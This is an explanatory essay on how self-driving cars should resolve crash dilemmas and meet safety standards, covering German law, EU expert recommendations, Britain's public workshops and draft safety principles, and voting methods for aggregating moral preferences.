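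The commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It said that killing by an automated system is always wrong. However, the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected of it, as with a death caused by a faulty airbag.

The members reached no full consensus on cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many will survive. It would "appear reasonable" to choose the action that kills the fewest people, but they recommended further study. Such cases clearly include the earlier example of the mother and child, but not one in which the car could hit a bystander on the pavement. If the brakes fail just before a fork, with five people on the left branch and one on the right, it is unclear whether the person on the right is already in danger, and therefore whether the car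 may base its choice on the number of deaths.

The commission's treatment of the car's own occupants is also unclear. It imagined a car on a hillside road that comes upon children playing and must either go over the cliff, killing its driver, or head towards the children. The commission objected that a programmer who settles this in advance, even correctly, takes a life-or-death decision away from the driver. This objection is weaker for a robotaxi, whose passenger never controlled the car. The commission also held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others. But under Rule 9, people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. The first principle seems to protect the driver and the second the children, so together they don't settle what the car should do.

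### What became law

Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the commission's results. In March 2021 the federal government (Bundesregierung) sent parliament a bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which became law almost unchanged that July.

Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may not apply any "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

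The German federal government said that any rule for dilemma cases must respect the guarantee of human dignity and the right to life in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. It chose a general framework for programmers over rules for particular dilemmas, because any list of dilemmas would be incomplete.

The framework leaves out much of Rule 9. Section 1e contains no ban on offsetting victims, no permission to minimise their number, and no special protection for people who took no part in creating the risk. The number of people in a group isn't a personal characteristic, so the wording allows a car to take it into account, and the duty to reduce harm might encourage this. But a court could decide that doing so violates human dignity, so manufacturers have to write their software without knowing whether it is allowed.

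It is also unclear whether a car may take into account who caused the danger. The commission's list covers personal characteristics, not conduct such as crossing on red. A planner that gives less weight to a jaywalker's risk, as Geisslinger's does, may therefore be lawful, but the act doesn't explicitly permit it.

A ministerial ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), last amended in May 2026, fills in some details. The car must detect people, animals and objects, predict their movements, weigh the risks, and then brake or swerve. If it can save its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, it may not put the occupants' protection ahead of theirs. This excludes what *According to Whose Morals?* calls the "Mercedes rule", an early suggestion that protecting passengers should come first.

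The ordinance requires less than the commission did. A car that chose at random between its passenger and a pedestrian would probably satisfy the ordinance, since it would rank neither below the other. But it would sacrifice the pedestrian half the time, which the commission's rule about uninvolved people seems to forbid.

The law can still protect children in other ways despite the ban on weighting people by age. The ordinance requires cars to follow special speed rules in places such as the road outside a school. A slower car has more time to stop, so children get extra protection without the car ranking people by age in a crash.

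The act also gives a human supervisor a role, though not in the crash itself. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass an obstacle, it must put itself in a safe state. It can then propose a manoeuvre to the supervisor, but it must not carry out any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. In an unavoidable crash there is no time for this, so the software decides alone. But the car's keeper must store data on crashes, near-crashes and unplanned swerves, and give the authorities the data they need for their work. Investigators may therefore be able to reconstruct the car's actions, even where the law sets no rule for them.

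### The European expert group

The European Commission, the EU's executive, also turned to specialists, setting up a group of 14 independent experts chaired by Bonnefon. Nick Reed, who later proposed the "ethical goal functions", was also a member. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), contains 20 non-binding recommendations.

The German commission mostly listed things a car must not do in a dilemma. The expert group also wanted to offer positive guidance, starting with ordinary driving. Every new model should cause no more physical harm than conventional driving, and no category of road user should face greater risk than before. Cleaner air or lighter traffic can't make up for extra injuries.

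Cars should also reduce existing inequalities. The group proposed comparing the harm each category of road user suffers with the time its members spend on the road. If cyclists suffer far more than their share, regulators may require cars to slow down near them or leave them more room, even if others get less. But the total harm to those others must not rise above its current level.

Awad's invented example, shown in the table, illustrates what this adds. Conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Both programs for self-driving cars, in the last two rows, make each category safer, so both pass the first test. The table also gives deaths per percentage point of road time if passengers account for 90 percent of that time and cyclists for 10 percent.

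| | Passengers | Cyclists | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 0.89 | 2.0 | 1.11 | 2.25 |
| 15 passengers and 5 cyclists die | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 1 passenger and 19 cyclists die | 0.01 | 1.9 | 1.89 | 171 |

The program that kills 19 cyclists fails the test of equality whether regulators measure the difference between the groups or the ratio. The other program saves three quarters of the cyclists and narrows the difference, but it slightly raises the ratio. Regulators would have to choose a measure, and the difference seems better here, because it would be perverse to reject a program for helping passengers proportionally even more than cyclists.

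The group doubted that anyone could regulate a car's exact behaviour in dilemma cases. It thought regulators may accept whatever behaviour emerges "organically" from a fair distribution of risk, provided that behaviour doesn't conflict with basic ethical and legal principles. A car would then need no separate crash program, because it would weigh everyone's risks as it always does, even when one of the people at risk was bound to be hurt.

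Weighting risks avoids ranking potential victims, but the weights still determine who gets hurt. The group insisted that extra caution around cyclists only corrects an existing inequality and doesn't place a higher value on their safety. That is a good reason to give cyclists' risk extra weight, but the same weight that makes cars pass them at a distance may also steer a car away from a cyclist and into someone else when a crash is unavoidable.

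The approach could also conflict with German law. The group suggested that cars might be more careful around young children, who are less predictable, and around wheelchair users and visually impaired people. This is hard to object to in ordinary driving, but if the extra caution carries over into an unavoidable crash, the car may be weighting lives by age or physical constitution. A manufacturer could switch off the extra caution once a crash is unavoidable, but then the car would need a separate crash program after all.

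### How much say did the public get?

The expert group gave the public a larger role than the German commission did. One of its guiding principles, "inclusive deliberation", is that the development of the cars should result from discussions with the wider public as well as with companies and officials. The group wanted such discussions about dilemmas and extra protection for vulnerable road users. Another recommendation calls for public participation, though its summary is mostly about giving people the knowledge to question the technology or refuse to use it.

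The group asked researchers, regulators and manufacturers to "reassure" the public about its approach to dilemmas and also to involve the public in deliberating on its implications. These aims are hard to combine, because people who deliberate might decide that they dislike the approach, and an organiser whose job is to reassure them may be unwilling to listen.

### What the EU requires for approval

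A manufacturer needs type approval to sell a vehicle model across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the detailed rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The German government had described its own act as an interim measure until EU rules existed, so a European answer to dilemma cases may eventually replace Germany's.

The EU's 2026 changes concern automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself with nobody inside. At parking speeds, a car is unlikely ever to have to choose between two lives. Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. According to a legal text on Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, the EU chose to lift this limit first for automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted on 3 March, amended the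 approval rules and, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*, sets safety standards and testing procedures for these systems.

The EU's AI Act doesn't settle the matter either. *According to Whose Morals?* finds that the Act requires procedures, such as documentation and human oversight, but doesn't resolve moral dilemmas. Manufacturers will also have to deal with a new UN regulation on automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026 according to GlobalAutoRegs.

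### Do the German rules match public opinion?

| Choice | Ethics Commission | German law | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or an animal | The person | The person | The person |
| A child or an elderly person | No distinction | No distinction | The child in a forced choice; 61 to 77% for equal treatment when Bigman and Gray offered it |
| More people or fewer | No offsetting, but reducing injuries "may be justifiable" | No explicit rule | More people, by 60 to 82% even when equal treatment was an option |
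| Occupants or people outside | No sacrifice of uninvolved people | People outside not ranked below occupants | Slight preference for pedestrians |

The ban on distinguishing by age seems to conflict with public opinion as measured by the Moral Machine. Paulo and colleagues report that the four characters visitors spared most were a baby, a little boy, a little girl and a pregnant woman. The ban fits the answers people gave when they could ask for equal treatment, but it fits less well with the small later experiment, in which most choices still favoured the young. German lawmakers can fairly claim that many people share their principle, but a crash that kills a child could test that support.

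The bigger gap is over whether a car should save the larger group. Most people want it to, while the commission allowed this only with reservations and parliament left the question open. Bonnefon has complained that citizens had no chance to voice their preferences where the specialists disagreed. The commission's account of its procedure supports the complaint, since it mentions expert speakers and test drives but no survey or citizens' panel. Its rules entitle the public to be informed about the technology, but not to be consulted.

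The complaint has some philosophical support. Savulescu and colleagues argue that public attitudes should count for much more where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists broadly agree. When 14 specialists can't agree on whether a car should save as many people as possible, it seems odd to ask only for more specialist studies. (Harris would presumably answer that a website isn't the place to ask.)

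Citizens did have an indirect say, because they elected the parliament that passed the act. Savulescu and colleagues accept that a law can be legitimate without popular support if the public takes part in producing it, for instance by electing the lawmakers. This argument supports the ban on weighting by age, which parliament enacted, but it gives little support to any rule on how the number of people at risk should count, because parliament didn't decide that question. Unless a court or regulator steps in, the engineers who write the software will decide it, and *According to Whose Morals?* warns that leaving such choices to private companies creates a democratic deficit.

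### What a majority may not decide

The German constitution also limits what any vote can change. Article 1 of the Basic Law declares human dignity inviolable, and not even a constitutional amendment may abolish that principle. If equal dignity means that the state may not treat one person's life as worth less than another's, parliament could not enact a preference for saving the rich, even if 90 percent of survey respondents held it. *According to Whose Morals?* predicts that most legal systems will reason similarly and so will restrict what software may do rather than order it to kill the smaller number.

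Equal dignity is a good reason not to turn survey results directly into law, but somebody still has to work out what it requires. Someone who favours sparing children could argue that this preference doesn't rank people, since everyone is young once and benefits in turn. The commission's own test, that a rule should lower everyone's risk equally, counts against this argument. Today's pensioners would bear the extra risk without having benefited as children, because there were no self-driving cars then.

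The same test gives more support to saving the larger group, at least where everyone is about equally likely to be in it. The Ethics Commission acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute the court's position on sacrificing innocent people, but told lawmakers to respect that position. It also thought that writing software before anyone knows who the victims will be is different from the case of a hijacked plane. If the court agreed, parliament could let cars save the larger group, and the public's preference for doing so would be a legitimate argument in that debate.

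## How did Britain use public deliberation to set a safety standard?

Britain asked 84 members of the public how well a self-driving car should drive before the government allows it on the road. This was a more ordinary question than the one Germany's specialists worked on, which was what a car may do when somebody is bound to get hurt. Parliament had already written the outline of an answer into law, so the participants could help say what the standard means and how high ministers should set it, but not whether to compare cars with human drivers at all.

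Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must decide that a car can drive itself safely and legally before it may do so on British roads with nobody monitoring it. The secretary must write a statement of safety principles to guide this decision, and Parliament must approve the statement. The principles aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer with the cars than without them.

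A car could meet either aim without meeting the other. In an invented example, an average driver causes ten injury crashes over some long distance, and a careful and competent driver causes six. A car that causes eight would make the roads safer wherever it replaced average drivers, but it would fall short of the careful and competent standard. A car that causes six would meet that standard, but the roads could still become more dangerous if people used it for journeys they used to make by train.

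### Three candidate standards

The phrase "careful and competent" came out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on the safety principles, the commissions considered three standards:

1. the safety of a competent and careful human driver
2. the safety of somebody who never causes a crash through their own fault
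3. better safety, overall, than the average human driver's

The second is the strictest about the car's own mistakes, since even careful people make some. But it seems to require nothing of the car when someone else makes the mistake and a good driver would still have avoided the crash. The third is probably the easiest to measure, because crash statistics cover all drivers, good and bad. But a car could be safer on average and still be worse for cyclists.

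Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The commissions therefore recommended in January 2022 that the transport secretary publish a standard. The government of the day proposed "competent and careful" and consulted on it, and 56 percent of respondents were in favour and 39 percent against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet even this one, so the 39 percent can't be read as a demand for more safety.

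In 2025, under the Act's framework, the department asked for evidence on how to describe and measure the standard. It received 80 responses and summarised them in a companion paper with the same main title, *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026). Sixty-five responses came from organisations, including nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers, but no disability groups.

Some respondents thought the standard was too low. They said it implied that the government accepted the present number of deaths, and that it ignored what machines can do. For example, some respondents mentioned that courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable time for a human driver to notice a danger and respond. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 21 metres in that time. If its software responded in half a second, it would travel only about 7 metres, and it would be odd to excuse a slower response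 just because a careful person could not have done better. Other respondents considered the standard realistic, and some pointed out that it is already above the level of average driving.

Only 15 of the 80 responses came from individuals, and someone who answers 39 questions about vehicle regulation is unlikely to be a typical road user. The department wanted to hear from the public more directly, so it commissioned workshops.

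### Six workshops

The workshops were deliberative research, in which members of the public receive information, question experts and discuss the issue before giving their views. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (March 2026) describes two workshops in each of three places: Leicester, the much smaller city of Stirling, and the Norfolk village of Acle with its surroundings. The 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers met separately. One of the organisers was Nick Reed, who had earlier proposed the "ethical goal functions".

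Participants first talked about using the roads. They then watched a video about self-driving cars, asked an expert questions and heard about the "careful and competent" benchmark. After that they sorted driving scenarios, discussed a journey to hospital and compared kinds of evidence that a car is safe. In online surveys before and after the workshop, they said whether they thought the benchmark was a reasonable way to judge the safety of self-driving cars.

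| Is the benchmark reasonable? | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

The number of people answering "yes" rose from 33 to 61, while "not sure" fell from 39 to 14 and "no" fell from 15 to 9. Most of the new support therefore seems to have come from people who had been undecided, although the totals don't show how each person's answer changed. The share who agreed that the same standard could apply to both people and machines also rose, from 54.6 percent before the workshops to 89.3 percent afterwards.

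### Why support rose

The phrase "careful and competent" did not mean much to people at first. One participant called it "quite woolly", and many did not realise it was meant to describe better-than-average driving. In one Stirling group, some thought about half of drivers already met the standard, while others thought it should mean the top 5 percent.

The facilitators showed participants a graph of driving quality that ran from dangerous up to careful and competent. Most participants thought the average driver was an unacceptable benchmark for a machine. Sceptics became more willing to support "careful and competent" once they saw that it was meant to be better than average, and according to the Department for Transport's workshop report, people accepted the benchmark only when this was clear.

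If people had misunderstood the phrase, someone needed to correct them, because an answer based on the wrong meaning is poor evidence of what people think about the standard. The graph's effect on their answers is therefore not by itself a reason to dismiss the increase. The correction was also accurate as far as it went. Average driving includes the driving of people who are drunk, distracted or careless, so a careful and competent driver is better than average. Not everyone went along with the organisers, either. One Stirling driver said the discussion had led to the conclusion that the phrase was "too vague and subjective to be a reliable benchmark".

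But "better than average" covers a wide range of standards. The workshop report says that participants came to see the benchmark as the "golden standard", and it recommends criteria that would set the benchmark at the level of the very best drivers. The government's draft of June 2026 does not commit to that level. Under the draft, a company that compares its cars with human drivers should use a comparison that represents British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules. Many ordinary people drive like that on most days. Participants may therefore have approved a higher standard than ministers later proposed, in which case the 72.6 percent is weaker support for the draft than it appears.

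The workshops also had no comparison group that got the video and the expert without the graph, so nobody can say how much of the change the graph caused. The survey question was only whether the benchmark was reasonable, so somebody could say yes and still prefer a stricter one, or agree with the participant who called it "the best we have out of a bad bunch".

The workshop report acknowledges that its sample was not representative of the country and recommends testing the wording on one that is. Such a survey could also measure how much the graph affects respondents' answers by showing it to a random half of them.

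### Drivers and non-drivers

In all three places, most people who drive thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed. They described frequent crashes and impatient motorists, although some admitted that bad driving is easier to remember than good driving.

Participants mostly took the same casualty statistics as confirming what they already thought of drivers. Those with a good opinion of drivers said the number of people killed or seriously injured was proportionate to the huge amount of driving people do, while those with a bad opinion said the number was high. Exceptions included a rural non-driver who changed from "yes" to "no" on whether drivers are careful and competent, after thinking about how often crashes happened on a nearby road.

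Non-drivers disagreed, however, about whether machines should face stricter rules. One in Norfolk wanted a higher benchmark and said, "I don't think it should be based on humans and what humans do." Some in Leicester argued that self-driving cars deserve some leniency too, since we don't ban all human drivers after one crash. The published percentages do not separate drivers from non-drivers, so they can't show which group the workshops influenced more.

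The two Norfolk groups differed on how strictly a car should follow the rules. Drivers wanted it to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, and not to be so cautious that it frustrated everyone behind it. Non-drivers wanted it to follow the Highway Code very closely, except to avoid an accident. This is much the same disagreement as the one about overtaking a cyclist across a solid line. It may arise because drivers think first of being stuck behind the car, while non-drivers think first of being in front of it.

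### What would convince them?

Participants mostly described good driving as a set of behaviours, such as leaving space, anticipating hazards, keeping calm and being considerate. They seldom mentioned casualty rates unless the facilitators brought them up. A group in Leicester agreed that arriving without an incident was not enough if the driver broke rules on the way.

Some of these qualities are difficult to test in a machine. Leicester participants wanted cars to have "common sense", and a few mentioned intuition, meaning the ability to notice from small signs that another road user is about to act. A regulator could test whether a car slows down when a pedestrian glances over a shoulder, but only if it had thought of including that sign in the test.

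People who judge driving by behaviour can also expect too much. When participants discussed descriptions of road incidents, they had already learned that the benchmark was high. They rarely accepted any excuse, and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incident. Earlier experiments had found people somewhat readier to make allowances for difficult situations. If the public takes "careful and competent" to mean "would have avoided it", people will see every crash as a failure to meet the promised standard, even though the department says nobody should expect zero collisions.

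However, when the final survey asked respondents which single kind of information they would trust most to show that a self-driving car is safe, most did not choose the car's behaviour.

| Most trusted evidence | Participants |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audit | 35 |
| Real-world safety outcomes, such as injury data | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent human driver | 11 |
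| Performance in difficult or rare scenarios | 8 |
| Clear explanations of how the system works | 6 |
| Experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

Only 11 of the 84 chose the comparison that the legal standard is based on. The others may have assumed that a certifier would make it for them, which would be sensible, since few people have the time or training to do it themselves.

No participant suggested that companies should set the standard, and many objected without prompting to letting them "mark their own homework". One driver in Leicester expected companies to make the service excellent at first to get people hooked, and then to let it slip. Participants preferred certification by government bodies, such as the department itself or the agency that runs driving tests. The department had paid for the workshops, which may be why participants thought of it. It also has its own stake,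 because it wants the cars on the road soon.

Dilemma cases hardly came up. The workshop report lists dozens of behaviours that people expect from self-driving cars, and one of them, from the Leicester drivers, is to "manage moral decisions". The report doesn't specify which decisions they had in mind. One scenario involved a child in the road, but Stirling's non-drivers concluded from it that the car should anticipate hazards and adapt its driving to them. Like Germany's ethics commission, they wanted the car to prevent the dilemma. This suggests that whom a car should spare is not the first question people think of when they have an afternoon's worth of other questions about the cars. But the organisers had asked them about careful driving, so it doesn't show that people have no views on the matter.

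### The draft principles

The government published its draft statement on 17 June 2026. It sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent human drivers, the lowest level the Act allows, and contains ten principles. In shortened form, self-driving cars should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
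5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the place where they operate

The draft matches the workshops most clearly in defining the standard through behaviour. The Department for Transport's consultation paper cites the participants' descriptions of good driving when it explains this choice. But it also cites the 2025 call for evidence, in which respondents named much the same behaviours, and a framework that two government agencies had adapted from the driving test. The department might well have written a similar list without the workshops, but they added some reassurance that ordinary road users also think about driving in this way.

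The department also assumes that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. That is plausible, but software can fail in ways that people don't. A car might signal correctly, keep its distance and brake smoothly in every test, then fail to recognise an overturned lorry. The department's mandatory yearly report on the cars' performance could reveal such a problem, but only after the cars are on the road.

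The draft does not, however, set the higher standard that some participants wanted. One had said that a car "needs to be exceptionally careful and competent". Earlier research by DG Cities, one of the firms that ran the workshops, found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support. The department cites this research but decided against a higher standard for three main reasons. Nobody has defined one, and many of the behaviours that respondents suggested for it were ones they had also suggested for the ordinary standard. A higher standard would also go beyond the emerging international rules, and its extra requirements would probably delay cars that could save lives.

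The first reason is fair but not decisive, because nobody had a precise definition of "careful and competent" either. The third resembles Bonnefon's argument about passenger-sacrificing cars. Its strength depends on how long the delay would be, which the paper doesn't estimate. If a higher standard made people more willing to use the cars, that might make up for some of the delay.

The department itself cites a study by Waymo of 56.7 million miles driven without a human, in which the company's cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. This supports the claim that self-driving cars can be safer than the average driver. It also suggests that at least one company might meet a higher standard, though the department warns that other companies' cars may perform differently.

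### Why there is no numerical target

A workshop participant and a respondent to the call for evidence both suggested a numerical standard, such as a required percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department replied that it would have too little data when deciding whether to authorise a car, because British trials are small and cover few places. Crash figures also arrive late, vary by type of road and depend on police records that are not always reliable.

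A rough calculation shows how serious the lack of data is. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of having none in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. Suppose, with an invented figure, that careful drivers have one fatal crash every 200 million miles. To be 95 percent confident that a self-driving car does better, even if it never has a fatal crash, a regulator would need

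$$e^{-m/200\,000\,000} \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad m \ge 600 \text{ million miles}$$

That is more than ten times the distance in Waymo's study, and no British pilot will drive nearly that far. The argument is much weaker for injuries, because they are far more common. If careful drivers had one injury crash every 2 million miles, 6 million miles without one would be enough.

So the department has a good reason not to make a numerical limit on deaths a condition for authorising a car. It has less reason to avoid numerical targets for the fleet once the cars have driven long distances, and Parliament could still ask for them. Without any such limit or target, the yearly report will have to state whether the cars are as safe as careful and competent drivers, whose crashes no official statistics count separately.

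### Risk to each group of road users

Principle 6 comes closest to addressing whom a car should protect. Under it, cars should seek to minimise risk to their occupants and to other road users, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". If a risk arises, they should seek to minimise the potential for harm.

In the 2025 call for evidence, 85 percent of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question wanted a principle of equality and fairness. Many wanted every group to become safer, not only road users on average. Some worried that cars might fail to recognise wheelchair users or people with guide dogs, or detect people who are not white less reliably. The department presents Principles 6 and 7 as its answer.

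But the word "disproportionate" weakens the promise. The consultation paper explains that better safety overall should not come from putting any group at greater risk, whereas the principle itself appears to allow a proportionate increase in a group's risk. Suppose self-driving cars cut a city's road deaths from 100 to 40 a year, but deaths among cyclists rise from 10 to 12. A company could argue that two extra deaths are proportionate when there are 62 fewer among everyone else. A cyclist could reply that any increase is disproportionate when every other group benefits. The draft doesn't settle which of them is right. The European expert group was clearer, because it wanted no category of road user to face a greater risk than before.

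The principle also gives little guidance on how a benefit should be shared. It would probably allow Awad's imaginary program that saved 79 passengers and one cyclist, since nobody's risk went up.

In dilemma cases, "minimise the potential for harm" seems to favour injuring fewer people, but the draft doesn't mention the number of people. Unlike German law, it also doesn't forbid a car to distinguish by age. Principle 7 even calls for cars to be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people, among others. That is good driving in ordinary traffic, but if a car had to hit either a child or an adult, the manufacturer couldn't tell from either principle what the software should do.

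### After the consultation

In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the consultation would stay open until September 2026 and that the final statement would come before Parliament in 2027. The government expects the rest of the regulatory framework to be ready in the second half of 2027.

In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, which represents the transport technology industry, calls the draft a strong and sensible foundation but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. Workshop participants who called the benchmark vague had asked for much the same, though probably for different reasons, since companies want to know what they must do to pass and pedestrians want to be sure that a company can't pass through persuasion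 alone.

A national standard also won't settle whether robotaxis run in a particular city. In October the London Assembly's transport committee published its own criteria for consenting to them, including road danger, congestion and how the vehicles deal with emergency services.

The international rules are nearly final. A United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months. Objections on that scale seem unlikely, since the European Union, Japan and Britain all support the regulation. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027, later than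 the estimate of about a month in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

The regulation requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, show that their test methods are credible, record data and keep monitoring their cars after sale. It also requires a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, which is the British standard with the adjectives reversed.

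The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) is preparing guidance on what "careful and competent" means. In May, Britain proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, according to a summary of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could, for instance, compare the car with a model of a good driver or test it against a list of behaviours. Another draft of the document adds that no single approach is presumed better. This flexibility makes sense while nobody knows which method works best, but it lets manufacturers be the first to define "careful and competent" for their own cars. The workshop participants would want an independent body to be able to reject a manufacturer's definition and to check that the car meets it.

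## How can conflicting preferences be turned into one rule?

A manufacturer, ministry or parliament writing the rules for self-driving cars will find that people want different things. The method it uses to count their preferences can decide which rule wins. A town of 100 citizens, for example, might have three proposals. Under rule A the town's cars cause the least total harm, under rule B they treat everyone equally, and under rule C they protect their occupants.

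| Citizens | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | A | C |
| 25 | C | B | A |

If each citizen votes for one rule, A wins with 40 votes. But 60 citizens prefer B to A and 75 prefer B to C, so B would beat either of the others in a head-to-head vote. B also wins under the Borda count, which gives a rule two points for every first place and one for every second place. B gets 135 points, A 115 and C 50.

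A comes first in the simple vote only because C's 25 supporters vote for a rule that can't win. If the law had already excluded C, they would have voted for B, and B would have beaten A by 60 to 40. They could also make B win by voting for it even though they prefer C. So the result of a simple vote can depend on which proposals that can't win are on the ballot, and on how many people vote honestly.

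Choosing the rule that beats every other rule in a head-to-head vote seems much fairer, but there may be no such rule. Suppose the 35 supporters of B ranked A last instead of C, and the 25 supporters of C ranked B last instead of A. Then A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Whichever rule the town picks, a majority would prefer a different one. Collective reflective equilibrium in practice might remove proposals that most moral theories reject, but the town would still need a way to count votes on the rest.

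### Averaging the voters

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed using mathematical models of people in place of actual voters, since there is no time to hold a vote in the half second before a crash. They built such a system from the Moral Machine's data.

They started with 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs would die and whether the victims were crossing legally. For each visitor separately, they then estimated the 23 weights that best explained that visitor's choices. If $\beta$ is the visitor's list of weights, and $x$ and $z$ describe two outcomes, the model is

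$$P(\text{visitor chooses } x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a difference in score into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, and a difference of 1 gives 84 percent.

Next they averaged the 1.3 million lists into one. The car would use these average weights only if it couldn't avoid a crash and the law didn't settle what to do. It would then score every available outcome and pick the highest-scoring one. In Germany, for instance, the ban on weighing personal characteristics would come first.

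Noothigattu and colleagues proved that after this averaging, the method of counting hardly matters. The outcome with the highest average score wins under the simple vote, the Borda count and Copeland's method, which picks the option that beats the most rivals one-to-one. The averaging hides the town's problem without solving it. The average model describes people who share the same values and sometimes make random errors, but the town has three camps with different values, and the methods disagree because of that split.

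Unlike a ballot, averaging also gives more influence to people who answer more consistently. In another invented example, 60 people lean slightly towards sparing passengers, with a weight of 0.2, and 40 lean strongly towards sparing pedestrians, with a weight of 1. The average leans towards pedestrians by 0.28, so in an otherwise even choice the car would always spare the pedestrians, although most people lean the other way. Strong convictions should perhaps count for more, but a large weight in this model may only mean that someone answered consistently, which is a poor reason to give them more say in who gets hurt.

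Noothigattu and colleagues report that the averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2 percent of cases with two options and 95.1 percent of cases with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with polling the models, but the comparison doesn't test whether the models agree with the people, since nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen in the test cases. The average visitor made about 14 choices, which is very little evidence for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten weights, 30 choices per person gave the right winner 84.3 percent of the time, and 100 choices gave it 92.4 percent.

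Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people. That would happen with random errors, but not with errors that most visitors share. A better example for a city to follow might be a Pittsburgh project involving some of the same researchers, in which a few dozen donors, volunteers, recipients and staff of a food charity helped decide where donations should go. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models then predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy.

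### What happens to the minority?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined the averaging step in a simplified population with a majority and a minority, each of whose members all agree with each other. In their model, averaging serves the minority worse the more its views differ from the majority's. A minority of 30 percent gets its way in about 26 percent of disputed cases, slightly less than its share of the population, if the groups disagree about half of all cases, but in only about 13 percent if they disagree about five in six.

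The problem gets worse if people answer strategically. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always exaggerate its answers enough to cancel out the minority's. If the two sides reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to a website had no reason to exaggerate, but a motoring club might if it knew that the answers would be used to program cars.

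One alternative is to pick a citizen at random for each crash and apply that person's model. The minority then wins a share of disputes in proportion to its size, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. But two identical crashes could end differently, and in the invented town a quarter of all crashes would follow rule C, which 75 citizens ranked last. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses models of countries as voters and tests voting rules that aim to give groups their share over a long series of decisions. The paper warns against using such models in applications. Taking turns works well for choosing restaurants, but a cyclist harmed in one crash doesn't benefit if their group wins the next. In the experiment by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, alternating between victims was the least popular way of being impartial.

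### Which rules could everyone live with?

Perhaps a society shouldn't look for one winner at all. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options deserve "collective consent", and leave the final choice among them to someone else. Each voter ranks the options and also says which ones are acceptable. A group of voters who all reject an option can then block it if

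$$\frac{|S|}{s} > 1 - \mu$$

where $|S|$ is the size of the group, $s$ is the number of voters who accept the option, and $\mu$ is the share of all the options that every member of the group prefers to it. (An option that nobody accepts fails automatically.)

If more people reject an option than accept it, the left side is greater than 1 and those who reject it can always block it. A smaller group can block it only if its members agree that the option is near the bottom of the list. This protects a minority with a shared and serious objection, but not one whose members object for unrelated reasons.

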